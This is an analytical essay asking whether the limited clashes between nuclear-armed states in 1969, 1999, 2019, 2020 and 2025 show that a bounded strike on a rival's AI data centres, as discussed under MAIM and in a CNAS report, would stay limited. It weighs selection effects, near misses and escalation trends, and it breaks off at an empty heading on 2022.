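# Selection effects in judging how far a strike on AI facilities could go from clashes that stayed limited

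## The clashes, the proposed strikes and the inference between them

States with nuclear weapons have fought each other directly only a few times. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in a border river in 1969, and India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. None of these fights led to nuclear use or full-scale war, and historians and strategists still disagree about why. Their disagreement now matters in practice because some American writers have begun to discuss attacking a rival's data centres to stop it from building a dominant AI system. The rival they mention most often is China, which has nuclear weapons.

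The question is whether a bounded strike on a nuclear-armed rival's AI facilities would stay bounded. For example, if a government hit a few of its rival's data centres with missiles and then stopped, would the rival stop too? An *AI facility* here means a data centre, with its power supply, that trains or runs advanced AI. A *bounded strike* is an attack that its planners restrict in targets, weapons and duration, and that they want the other side to see as restricted. If the planners intend to stop after six missiles, the people watching the missiles arrive don't know that. A *nuclear-armed pair* is two rival states that both have nuclear weapons.

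### Two proposals for striking AI facilities

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither had a reason to attack. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage ranges from covertly degrading a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the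 leading AI powers.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the reasoning behind MAIM. The argument is that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival alone builds artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain. They will therefore use force to prevent it, through cyberattacks on data centres or even "kinetic" strikes (attacks with bombs and missiles) on the computing and energy infrastructure needed for training. So MAIM is partly a forecast of what frightened governments will do and partly a proposal to use the threat of such attacks as a deterrent.

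MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction in that it assumes states will carry out at least some of the sabotage, whereas a nuclear launch would have meant that mutual assured destruction had failed. A government that threatens to bomb a data centre has to convince its rival that it would do so, which is hard if everyone expects the bombing to end in nuclear war. But as Cold War strategists argued, a threat can deter even when carrying it out would be reckless, so long as the rival fears that events might get out of control. MAIM may therefore work as a deterrent even if a strike could not be contained, but it does seem to need a containable strike as a plan for when deterrence has failed.

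The other proposal comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its paper *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published on 27 August with former White House official Jacob Stokes as lead author, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. The paper assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether it is coming, and examines what the United States and China would face in four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. One of its nine recommendations is that Washington use a scenario exercise to work out in what circumstances, and by what means, it might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Others are to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels with Beijing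 on AI.

The report discusses strikes in its body but not in its executive summary. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the passage. Stokes lists the options roughly from least to most dangerous. He covers sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack earlier, and writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He puts kinetic attack last and writes that it "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". This is much more guarded than TechRadar's headline. TechRadar also wrongly claims that the report treats AGI as inevitable.

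Stokes went somewhat beyond an exercise in remarks at an online event about the report, though not in its text. He said US agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The Chinese reaction came in *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an opinion piece in the state-run newspaper Global Times rather than a government statement. It called the idea a fantasy and talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism".

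### The clashes that people cite

A *limited clash* is fighting between a nuclear-armed pair that ended without nuclear use or full-scale war. Five examples make up the usual list.

| Clash | Date | Parties | Highest level of violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sino-Soviet border fighting | March to August 1969 | Soviet Union and China | Ground combat with armour, artillery and rockets |
| Kargil | May to July 1999 | India and Pakistan | Weeks of infantry and artillery combat, with Indian air strikes on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir |
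| Balakot | February 2019 | India and Pakistan | An Indian air strike inside Pakistan, Pakistani air strikes in reply, and an air battle |
| Galwan | June 2020 | India and China | Hand-to-hand fighting with clubs and stones, at least 24 deaths |
| India–Pakistan fighting | May 2025 | India and Pakistan | Missile, drone and air strikes, including on air bases, in both countries |

The events in the table are very different. The soldiers at Galwan used no firearms, while Kargil was by some definitions a war. India took part in four of the five clashes and Pakistan in three. The United States took part in none, which makes the list harder to apply to an American strike on China.

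The list also depends on who compiles it. Soviet pilots fought American pilots over Korea in the early 1950s, when both countries already had nuclear weapons, but both governments kept quiet about it, and lists like this one often omit the episode. There is better reason to omit Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, the subject of Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, because Iran has no nuclear weapons.

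The table includes a clash only if it ended without nuclear use, so all five rows were bound to share that outcome. It is more informative that no fight between nuclear-armed states has ended in nuclear use. Such fighting is a *zero-event record*, a series of trials in which the feared outcome has never occurred.

### From the clashes to the strike

The reasoning that would carry someone from this table to a strike on AI facilities goes roughly as follows.

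1. These clashes stayed limited.
2. They stayed limited because there are limits on violence between nuclear-armed states, and governments respect them.
3. A bounded strike on a rival's AI facilities would fall below those limits.
4. So the strike would stay limited.

The limits in premises 2 and 3 are *escalation limits*. An escalation limit is the level of violence above which nuclear use would follow in a given crisis. Treating the limit as a sharp line is surely too neat, since the chance of nuclear use in a real crisis probably rises with the violence, perhaps slowly at first and then fast. But a sharp limit is easier to reason with, and the problems below don't depend on the limit being sharp.

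Advocates of such strikes mostly leave this inference implicit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take mutual assured destruction as their model, which is about why states don't start fights, whereas the table covers fights that had already started. The summary, recommendations and introduction of the CNAS report cite none of the five clashes, and Stokes, who warns about kinetic attack, seems unlikely to accept line 4. It would be unfair to attribute the argument to either proposal.

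Still, anyone who believes that a missile strike on a data centre could stay limited needs some reason to believe it, and outside these clashes there is very little direct evidence about what nuclear-armed states do once they are shooting at each other. TechRadar already applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks, which are a less severe step. It finds it reasonable to assume that a cyberattack on Chinese AGI would not bring large-scale retaliation, citing the number of cyberattacks that China has launched on American critical infrastructure. That argument infers that a new attack would stay limited because past ones did. It has an obvious gap, since stealing data or planting a foothold does much less harm than destroying a project that a government thinks its future depends on. By contrast, the same article says that bombing would effectively be a declaration of war and would probably bring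 retaliation. It cites Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres only as evidence that bombing can knock out AI systems, not as evidence about how a nuclear-armed rival would respond.

Several *selection effects* weaken the numbered argument. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the cases people observe are not a random sample of the cases they care about. It helps to treat these effects separately because they weaken different premises, and a reply that defends one premise may not defend another.

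Premise 1, that the clashes stayed limited, is true, but it is unclear how much we can infer from it. There are only five cases, and three of them involve the same two countries. Another problem is *survivorship bias*, the selection effect that arises when failures drop out of the record, as when somebody judges the risk of opening a restaurant by visiting the restaurants that are still open. Survivorship bias becomes an *observer selection effect* when the failure would have removed the people who keep the record. If the fighting of 1969 had grown into a general nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it. These problems affect whether a record containing only limited clashes is surprising enough to teach us anything.

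Premise 2 is about why the clashes stayed limited, and a cause is much harder to establish from a table than an outcome. One rival explanation is luck. A *near miss* is an episode in which nuclear use did not happen but, on the evidence, easily could have. If some of the five clashes were near misses, respect for limits explains less of the outcome than premise 2 implies.

Another rival explanation is *strategic selection*, in which states choose which clashes to enter according to the risk they expect. A surgeon who turns away every patient with a weak heart will have excellent survival figures, but those figures shouldn't reassure a patient with a weak heart. Similarly, if governments have mostly fought when they judged the fight containable, their record describes containable fights. That record would apply to a strike on AI facilities only if the attacker chose the occasion with similar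 care, and an attacker who fears that a rival is months from superintelligence may not feel free to wait for a safe one.

An *unfought strike* is an attack that leaders considered but did not launch. Unfought strikes are like the patients whom the surgeon turned away, and they don't appear in the table. Their absence weakens premise 2 to the extent that leaders held back because they feared nuclear retaliation. It matters less if they held back because the bombs might miss or allies might object. Unfought strikes also bear on premise 3, because an attack that leaders thought too dangerous to launch suggests where they believed the limit was.

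Premise 3 places a new kind of attack below the escalation limits found in past clashes. This assumes that border fighting and air raids are the right *reference class*, the set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to estimate a new one. It also requires more information about the limit than each clash provides. Write $V$ for the highest level of violence in a past clash and $L$ for the escalation limit in that crisis. Since there was no nuclear use, $V$ stayed at or below $L$, and the clash reveals nothing else about $L$. It is a *censored observation*, a measurement that shows only that a value lies at or above some point. Galwan, for instance, shows only that the limit in that crisis was above a fight with clubs and stones, which nobody doubted.

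Now write $V^*$ for the violence of the proposed strike and $L^*$ for the limit in the crisis in which it would happen. The planner wants $V^* \le L^*$. A past clash supports this if two further things are true:

- the strike is no more violent than the clash was, so that $V^* \le V$;
- the limit in the new crisis is at least as high as in the old one, so that $L^* \ge L$.

Then $V^* \le V \le L \le L^*$, and the strike falls within the limit. (A strike can of course be more violent than anything in the table and still fall within the limit. The table just wouldn't be a reason to think so.)

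Whether the first condition holds depends on how violence is measured. A few missiles on a remote data centre at night might kill far fewer people than Kargil did, but they could rank above everything in the table by the value of what they destroy or by how far inside the country they land. It isn't clear which measure the attacked government would use.

The second condition looks harder to meet, because the reason for striking also bears on $L^*$. Under MAIM's reasoning, a state strikes because a rival's superintelligence would threaten its survival. If the rival sees its own project as equally important, it may see losing the project as a threat to its survival too, and its limit could then be much lower than it was in a quarrel over an uninhabited island or a mountain ridge. CNAS, however, argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have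 to turn the technology into wealth and power. It also argues that AGI is not, at least yet, the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. If that is right, Beijing might tolerate more before considering nuclear use, but Washington would also have much less reason to strike.

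## The view that repeated restraint shows where the limits lie

Some people think that none of the limited clashes went nuclear because both governments in each one feared a nuclear war. On this view, that fear leads each government to keep its aims modest and its targets few, and to look for signs that the other is doing the same. They count each new clash that stays limited as further evidence that this fear produces restraint.

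Menon (2025), in *Will India or Pakistan resort to the nuclear option?*, describes this as a "two-step logic". Nuclear weapons discourage the states that own them from going to war with each other. If they go to war anyway, "they will strive to keep it limited so as to avert nuclear escalation". Menon, a political scientist, doesn't think this is an ironclad law, but he says it "has held up for a generation" and applies it to China and the United States as well as to India and Pakistan. He wrote on 8 May 2025, the day after India fired missiles into Pakistan, and took both sides' nuclear weapons as grounds for optimism. The fighting got much worse over the next two days and then stopped. The outcome supports his view, though anyone who simply predicted that this clash would end like the earlier ones would also have been right.

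The mechanism also offers a way around the problem of censored observations, because leaders sometimes leave evidence of what they held back and why. If a government keeps a weapon out of the fight because its rival might mistake it for a nuclear one, that suggests where the government believed the limit was. This view therefore relies more on the details of the fighting than on how it ended.

### Balakot, February 2019

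On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary personnel at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India said was a training camp at Balakot, run by the militant group that had claimed the attack. Balakot lies outside Kashmir, in territory India had not bombed since the 1971 war. Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, recounts in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that Indian officials stressed that they had chosen "a non-military terrorist target" and that the operation was over. Satellite images later suggested the bombs had hit little besides vegetation.

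Pakistan's reply is better evidence of deliberate restraint. According to Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Pakistan's leaders told their air force to lock on to five targets, photograph them and drop its weapons 500 yards away, in daylight, to show India what it could have hit. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. The account rests on Pakistani sources, and Yusuf later became Pakistan's national security adviser. If the pilots had aimed at the targets and missed, Pakistan would still have had reason to say they missed on purpose.

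India then prepared to fire missiles if Pakistan did not return the pilot. Pakistan convened its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, and a military spokesman said, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means". Pakistan released the pilot on 1 March. Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, later said it took his diplomats a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration, and Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistani leaders saw no real threat that India would put nuclear warheads on its missiles. But if Pompeo is even roughly right, careful targeting did not prevent a nuclear scare.

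The Indian government said publicly that its raid on Balakot had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff, meaning the doctrine of "full spectrum deterrence", which holds out the possibility of nuclear use against even small conventional attacks. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. But in January 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general who oversaw Pakistan's nuclear forces, had described much higher thresholds. He said Pakistan would consider nuclear use if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or caused large-scale internal subversion. A single raid on a hillside came nowhere near any of these, so while it may have discredited the vaguest version of the threat, it did not test Kidwai's thresholds.

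### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a chronology by the political scientist Christopher Clary, describes how India tried to keep the attack small. Seven of the nine sites were close to Indian-administered Kashmir, and none was a Pakistani military target. The operation lasted 25 minutes, and India then told the Pakistani army that it was over unless Pakistan escalated.

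India probably lost several aircraft that day, and Clary thinks its decision to attack only militant sites and leave Pakistan's air defences alone may have contributed. If so, the losses are better evidence for the mechanism than any official statement, because a government that accepts extra danger to its pilots to limit its targets presumably cares about limiting them.

Pakistan could have stopped there, since it could claim to have punished the attackers and India could claim to have hit the militants. Instead, it retaliated. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* describes Pakistani drones attacking 15 locations on the night of 7 May, and drones and missiles attacking 36 on 8 May. India responded by striking air defence radars, including one in Lahore, and called this proportionate. But Pakistani spokesmen had publicly denied sending the first drones,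 so the Indian strikes looked like a new attack to the Pakistani public.

The heaviest exchanges came on the night of 9 May and the following morning. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and said it had hit 26 targets, while India fired cruise missiles at air bases across Pakistan. Sood counts nine airfields, and Gupta (2025), an editor at the Indian magazine *Swarajya*, counts at least eleven bases. A ceasefire began at 5 p.m. on 10 May. Fewer than 200 people died in the four days, more than 50 of them in firing across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the fighting the worst direct violence between the two countries since the Kargil war.

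Even then, neither army tried to seize ground. Faisal, Khan and Saadia (2026), in *Pakistan's New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited*, write that Pakistan also deliberately kept its Babur cruise missile out of the fighting. The Babur can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the organisation that guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons holds all the Babur missiles, so getting one ready would have looked like preparation for nuclear use. This is close to what the mechanism predicts, because Pakistan held back a useful weapon for fear of how India and the United States would interpret its use.

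Neither India nor Pakistan attacked the other's nuclear installations either. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* credits a 1988 agreement under which they promise not to attack these sites and exchange lists of them every January. The two governments knew where this limit lay because they had written it down in peacetime. The United States and China have no comparable public agreement covering data centres.

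But not every limit came from fear of nuclear weapons. No piloted aircraft appears to have crossed the border during the four days. Clary takes this as a sign of how seriously each air force took the other's air defences, though it could be mistaken for restraint.

### Whether anyone threatened to use nuclear weapons

Within hours of the ceasefire, Gupta wrote that India had "decisively debunked" the idea that a serious Indian attack would automatically lead to nuclear war. Two days later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that "nuclear blackmail" would not deter India. But in a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in February 2026, Sood concludes that neither side made nuclear threats, or gestures that raised the prospect of nuclear escalation, during the four-day conflict. In another Carnegie paper from the same month, Yusuf and Zeb find "No nuclear signalling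 of note". Their agreement is more convincing because Sood and Yusuf served opposing governments, although both governments like to appear responsible.

Pakistan came closest to a nuclear threat over water. India had suspended the treaty that divides the Indus rivers, and Pakistan's National Security Committee warned that Pakistan would answer any diversion of its water with "full force across the complete spectrum of National Power". Yusuf and Zeb treat this as a tangential reference to nuclear weapons. The warning does recall Kidwai's threshold of economic strangulation, and Indian officials had publicly threatened to withhold water. But if Pakistan made no real nuclear threat in 2025, India had little to defy except Pakistan's standing doctrine, which it had already defied in 2019.

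President Trump gives a different account. After the ceasefire, which his administration had helped to broker, he said, "We stopped a nuclear conflict." On 8 May Vice President JD Vance had called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving what officials described as alarming intelligence, Vance phoned Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. The administration has not made the intelligence public. Clary notes that the call came before the heaviest strikes and before Pakistan's public statements about its National Command Authority, so neither can explain the alarm. He suggests that the Americans may have seen Pakistan preparing conventional missiles or detected a change in the readiness of its nuclear weapons, but the evidence is inconclusive.

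Yusuf and Zeb offer a reason to doubt Trump's version. Pakistan would have to take several preparatory steps before it could credibly threaten nuclear use, and there is no public evidence that it began them in any of the crises they studied. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out nuclear danger, since a government that feared for its arsenal might prepare to use it without announcing anything.

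Nur Khan, one of the bases India hit, is just over a mile from the organisation responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. In a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld, Clary said that Pakistan may have perceived the attack as more dangerous than India intended. Pakistan's foreign minister said it "left us with no option but to retaliate". Trump may be right that the crisis came close to nuclear use, but nobody outside a few governments can check, and he has an obvious interest in claiming credit.

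The American role matters to how the clashes stayed limited, even if nuclear use was never close. In the crises that Yusuf and Zeb describe, both sides aimed much of their signalling at Washington, expecting it to restrain the other. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) calls this outsourcing escalation control to third parties. If the Americans supplied part of the restraint, the clashes are weaker evidence of what two frightened governments do when left alone. Governments may also fight harder when they expect somebody to step in. After an American strike on China, the United States, the usual mediator, would be one of the combatants.

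### Russia's declared red lines

The war in Ukraine provides the other main body of evidence, although Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. It is relevant because Russia has repeatedly invoked the risk of nuclear war to deter Ukraine's nuclear-armed supporters, and Ukraine and those supporters have since done several things that Russia had warned against.

In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the idea of Russian red lines had crumbled there. In September President Vladimir Putin warned that Western countries would be at war with Russia if they let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into it. Ukraine fired American and British missiles into Russia that November. Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine with a lower declared threshold, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, without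 a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from lorries deep inside Russia and hit long-range bombers at several bases. Some of those bombers are part of Russia's nuclear forces. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine had listed attacks that would undermine its ability to respond with nuclear weapons as grounds for nuclear use.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons after any of these events, which shows that its escalation limit was higher than several of its declared red lines. However, a government that wants to frighten its opponents has good reason to declare its red lines too low, so the events do not show how much higher the actual limit was.

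The Russian cases also fit the mechanism less well than they appear to. Sood observes that the United States and Ukraine's other major supporters ruled out direct involvement from the beginning. American and Russian forces therefore did not openly fight each other, which supports the first step of Menon's logic, that nuclear states avoid war, but is little evidence for the second, that they keep a war limited once they are in it. Fear of Ukrainian nuclear retaliation also can't explain why Russia did not use nuclear weapons, because Ukraine has none. Russia may have feared the American response or Chinese disapproval, or may have seen little military use for the weapons. The nuclear scare of autumn 2022 suggests that American officials, at least, did not think Russian restraint was assured.

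Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers looks more like a bounded strike on AI facilities than any of the South Asian clashes do, because a few cheap weapons destroyed very valuable aircraft far inside a nuclear-armed state. But Russia and Ukraine had already been at full-scale war for more than three years, whereas a peacetime strike on a Chinese data centre would start the fighting.

### The same argument about AI

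Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM with arguments of a similar form. One objection is that MAIM doesn't meet the conditions that made mutual assured destruction work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured destruction has helped prevent nuclear war for most of a century, even though reality has strained its assumptions in several ways.

Another objection is that MAIM lacks clear red lines, but its proponents reply that vague ones can work too. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be. The "US power grid has not been taken down by a cyberattack".

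In both replies, Hendrycks and Khoja give fear of the consequences much of the credit for the fact that a disaster has not happened. They also say that the case for MAIM depends on the particular features of AI and that the comparison with mutual assured destruction is a teaching device. The power grid is still a weak example, because a rival has little to gain from blacking out American cities in peacetime. We can't easily tell whether the threat deterred a rival or the rival never wanted to attack.

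If nuclear threats have protected the grid, the grid example is weaker evidence that a strike on AI facilities would stay limited. In that case, nuclear-armed states already believe that a severe enough attack on each other's critical infrastructure could bring nuclear retaliation. A missile strike on a data centre and its power supply looks more like such an attack than like a raid on a militant camp.

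Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use an escalation ladder, starting with mild sabotage and moving to harsher measures if the rival carries on. With each step, the state is supposed to warn the rival that worse may follow. India has been doing something like this to Pakistan for ten years.

### Strikes that reach further each time

The most serious objection to this view, drawn from the same South Asian evidence, is that India's attacks have reached further in each crisis since 2016, when India first publicly claimed a raid across the Line of Control.

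| Year | Deaths in the attack that India was answering | What India hit | Pakistan's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 19 soldiers | Militants' launch pads in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, in one night of ground raids | Denied that the raids had happened |
| 2019 | At least 40 paramilitary personnel | One alleged training camp beyond Kashmir, from the air | Air strikes in Indian-administered Kashmir |
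| 2025 | 26 civilians | Nine alleged militant sites, some in Punjab, then air defences and air bases across Pakistan | Drones and missiles against Indian bases and cities |

The attacks that India was answering did not grow in the same way. The 2025 attack killed fewer people than the 2019 one, yet India's response was far larger. This suggests that India went further partly because it had got away with smaller responses before. Yusuf and Zeb quote an Indian journalist who said that Pakistan's failure to retaliate in 2016 had emboldened people in the Indian establishment.

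If the three clashes had levels of violence $V_1 < V_2 < V_3$ and the same escalation limit $L$, then $L \ge V_3$, since none of them went nuclear. People who trust the record can fairly call this good news, because nobody could have shown in 2016 that the limit was so high. But the remaining margin, $L - V_3$, is smaller than it was in 2016, and the clashes don't reveal its size.

The belief that crises will stay limited may itself make them escalate. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* reports that both governments believe their crises won't reach the nuclear level. It links India's growing willingness to fight to the stability-instability paradox, the idea that when neither side expects a nuclear war, both feel safer starting smaller fights. Faisal and colleagues make a related point about Pakistan, which has since built a separate force for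 its conventional rockets so that it can strike Indian bases without seeming to prepare for nuclear use. This makes a limited war easier to control and therefore more tempting to fight.

Clary expects the crises to keep growing more severe, and South Asian Voices (2025) likewise describes a more violent spiral each time. After the ceasefire, Modi said that India would treat any terrorist attack as an act of war and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Sood takes this as a warning that India may not limit its next response to terrorist targets.

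The two countries also disagree about what the May 2025 clash showed. Gupta thinks it showed that India can punish Pakistan without nuclear war. A Pakistani commentary, Geo News' *Beyond Chagai*, says it showed that "there is no space for limited war" between the two. If the clash had revealed a limit to both sides, they would probably agree roughly on where it was. Instead, each may go into the next crisis expecting the other to back down first.

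People who trust the record can reasonably reply that if the fighting were approaching the nuclear limit, Pakistan should be issuing more nuclear warnings as the violence rises, since warnings are easy to issue and it badly wants India to stop. Yet Yusuf and Zeb write that provocative nuclear talk has decreased with each crisis since 1998, and suggest that both sides may have grown confident that deterrence holds. And in 2025 India still came nowhere near taking a large part of Pakistan's territory or destroying most of its forces. On this reading, India has been escalating but remains far below the nuclear limit, and Pakistan's relative silence is a sign that it knows this.

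The decline in nuclear signalling was less steady than Yusuf and Zeb say, which weakens the reply. By their own account, there was practically none in the Mumbai crisis of 2008, whereas in 2019 Pakistan publicised a meeting of its nuclear command, which looks more like an increase. The comparison between 2002 and 2025 is much stronger, since Pakistan tested several nuclear-capable missiles within days in 2002 but signalled less in 2025, when the two countries were actually fighting. However, Pakistan might stay quiet because its limit is far off, or because its leaders have come to assume that no crisis will reach it. In the second case, India could not tell from Pakistan's quiet how close the next strike would come to that limit.

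## The view that luck kept some of these clashes limited

The ceasefire of May 2025 didn't show how close India had come to Pakistan's threshold for using nuclear weapons. A crisis with a one in ten chance of nuclear use still ends without it nine times in ten, so some scholars doubt that a good outcome is strong evidence of low risk. They also make the stronger claim that the outcome of some nuclear crises didn't depend on anyone's control.

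Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, built his case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) from the history of American nuclear weapons. One example is from 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal to take off, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors believing that war had started. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway flashing his lights. The aircraft were there to shoot down Soviet bombers, so a mistaken take-off would probably not have started a war, but the officer's action was not part of any plan for preventing one.

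In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, focuses more on what governments learn from such episodes. He argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger, and he draws on previously unused French documents about the Cuban crisis. He also disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. Menon's two-step logic depends on something close to that assumption, because Menon argues that fear of escalation is what keeps a war limited.

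### What Pelopidas means by luck

In Pelopidas's sense, a crisis ends luckily when people avoid an unwanted nuclear explosion for reasons other than their control over the weapons. The controls may be missing, fail, or even make matters worse, and the explosion still doesn't happen. This differs from the everyday sense of luck as an unlikely good result.

An outcome can therefore be lucky without being improbable. If a driver's brakes fail as he reaches a junction at four in the morning, he will most likely get across unharmed because there is hardly any traffic. But his brakes did nothing to keep him safe, and the same failure at noon would be more dangerous. An improbable outcome can also owe a good deal to skill, as when a mountain guide brings a party down through a storm that kills most climbers.

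Premise 2 of the argument from the clashes is that they stayed limited because governments respect limits on violence. If luck in this sense kept a clash limited, premise 2 is false for that clash, even if the chance of nuclear war was small throughout. Whatever kept the clash limited may also be absent next time, just as the road may not be empty next time.

Two of President Kennedy's advisers credited luck for the outcome of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet* quotes Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, who put it down to "plain dumb luck". Hatfield, in *Luck in war*, quotes Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who said that both sides had "lucked out", and contrasts him with Donald Rumsfeld, who credited resolve and courage. But Acheson had urged Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, so luck was a convenient explanation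 for why the president's milder choice had worked. Rumsfeld had no part in the crisis and was talking about the whole Cold War. Their verdicts are less useful than a close look at what stopped particular clashes from escalating.

### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962 American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives that the US Navy used to signal submarines to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signal, but the message doesn't seem to have reached the submarine. The Americans didn't know that B-59 carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. To them the hunt seemed to have gone well, since the submarine surfaced that evening and later sailed away.

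The rest became known mainly around a 2002 conference in Havana. Vadim Orlov, who had led a radio intelligence team on board, described failing batteries, heat above 45 degrees, men fainting, and no contact with Moscow. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided during the explosions that war might already have begun and ordered his men to get the nuclear torpedo ready. Savitsky calmed down and surfaced after talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, who was travelling on B-59.

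In the popular version, which Nautilus repeats, two senior officers wanted to fire at an American aircraft carrier and Arkhipov vetoed them. Orlov's account is less tidy, and it isn't clear that Savitsky needed Arkhipov's consent. Orlov was also recalling events from forty years earlier, and a captain from the same group of submarines has doubted his story. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in *Nuclear Folly* (2021), places the worst moment after B-59 had surfaced. An American aircraft dropped flares to photograph it, and Savitsky took them for an attack and ordered a dive. A sailor's searchlight jammed in the hatch as he climbed down. The delay gave Arkhipov, who was still on the bridge, time to see that an American destroyer was signalling an apology.

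We don't know how near Savitsky came to firing. If he had fired, a nuclear explosion at sea might not have led to a general war, though it is hard to be confident of that, since a Soviet crew had also shot down an American spy plane over Cuba that day. But both versions count against the view that fear at the top keeps a crisis limited. Kennedy and Khrushchev were badly frightened by then and looking for a way out, but neither knew what was happening on B-59. If Plokhy is right about the searchlight, luck in exactly Pelopidas's sense helped prevent a launch.

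The episode is weaker evidence of how often this happens. It also was not part of any of the five clashes on the usual list, so it shows that luck can decide a nuclear crisis but not that luck decided any of those five.

### Kargil in 1999

At Kargil, one of the clashes on the list, Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control, and India spent weeks driving them off. India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line, which made the fight harder for the soldiers climbing the ridges. At the time, both governments seemed to be managing the war, though foreign observers worried because both countries had tested nuclear weapons only a year earlier.

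In 2002 Bruce Riedel, who had advised President Clinton on South Asia, published a more alarming account. He wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment. When Clinton met the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, on 4 July 1999, he asked whether Sharif knew how far his army had gone with its nuclear missiles. Riedel says Sharif seemed taken aback. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded the Pakistani army in 1999, denied the whole story in his 2006 memoir, writing that Pakistan didn't yet have an operational nuclear capability.

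Both men had a stake in their accounts. Riedel's makes Clinton's diplomacy look vital, and Musharraf, who had launched the Kargil operation, had good reason to say it had been safe. They could both be partly right if American analysts saw missiles moving and misread the purpose.

In *How Dangerous Was Kargil?* (2019), Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald offer a way to judge how dangerous a crisis was without first settling that dispute. They ask whether either side had an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and whether the leaders could control escalation. A crisis is most dangerous when there is such an incentive and leaders have little control. They compare Kargil with other nuclear crises and find it less dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis.

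The answer to their first question is more reassuring. Pakistan was losing ground it had just taken, not its own territory, and India's army never came near the thresholds Kidwai later described. Neither country could hope to destroy the other's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The answer to the second is more worrying, because both arsenals were new and Sharif, the civilian leader, may not have known everything his generals were doing. If he really was surprised on 4 July, he didn't know enough to feel the fear that was supposed to restrain Pakistan.

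Luck probably isn't why Kargil stayed limited, then. But if it stayed limited because neither side had a reason to use nuclear weapons first, it gives the other view little support, because it can't show that a government with such a reason would hold back. A government that has just lost its most important AI project to a missile strike might think it has one.

### September and October 2022

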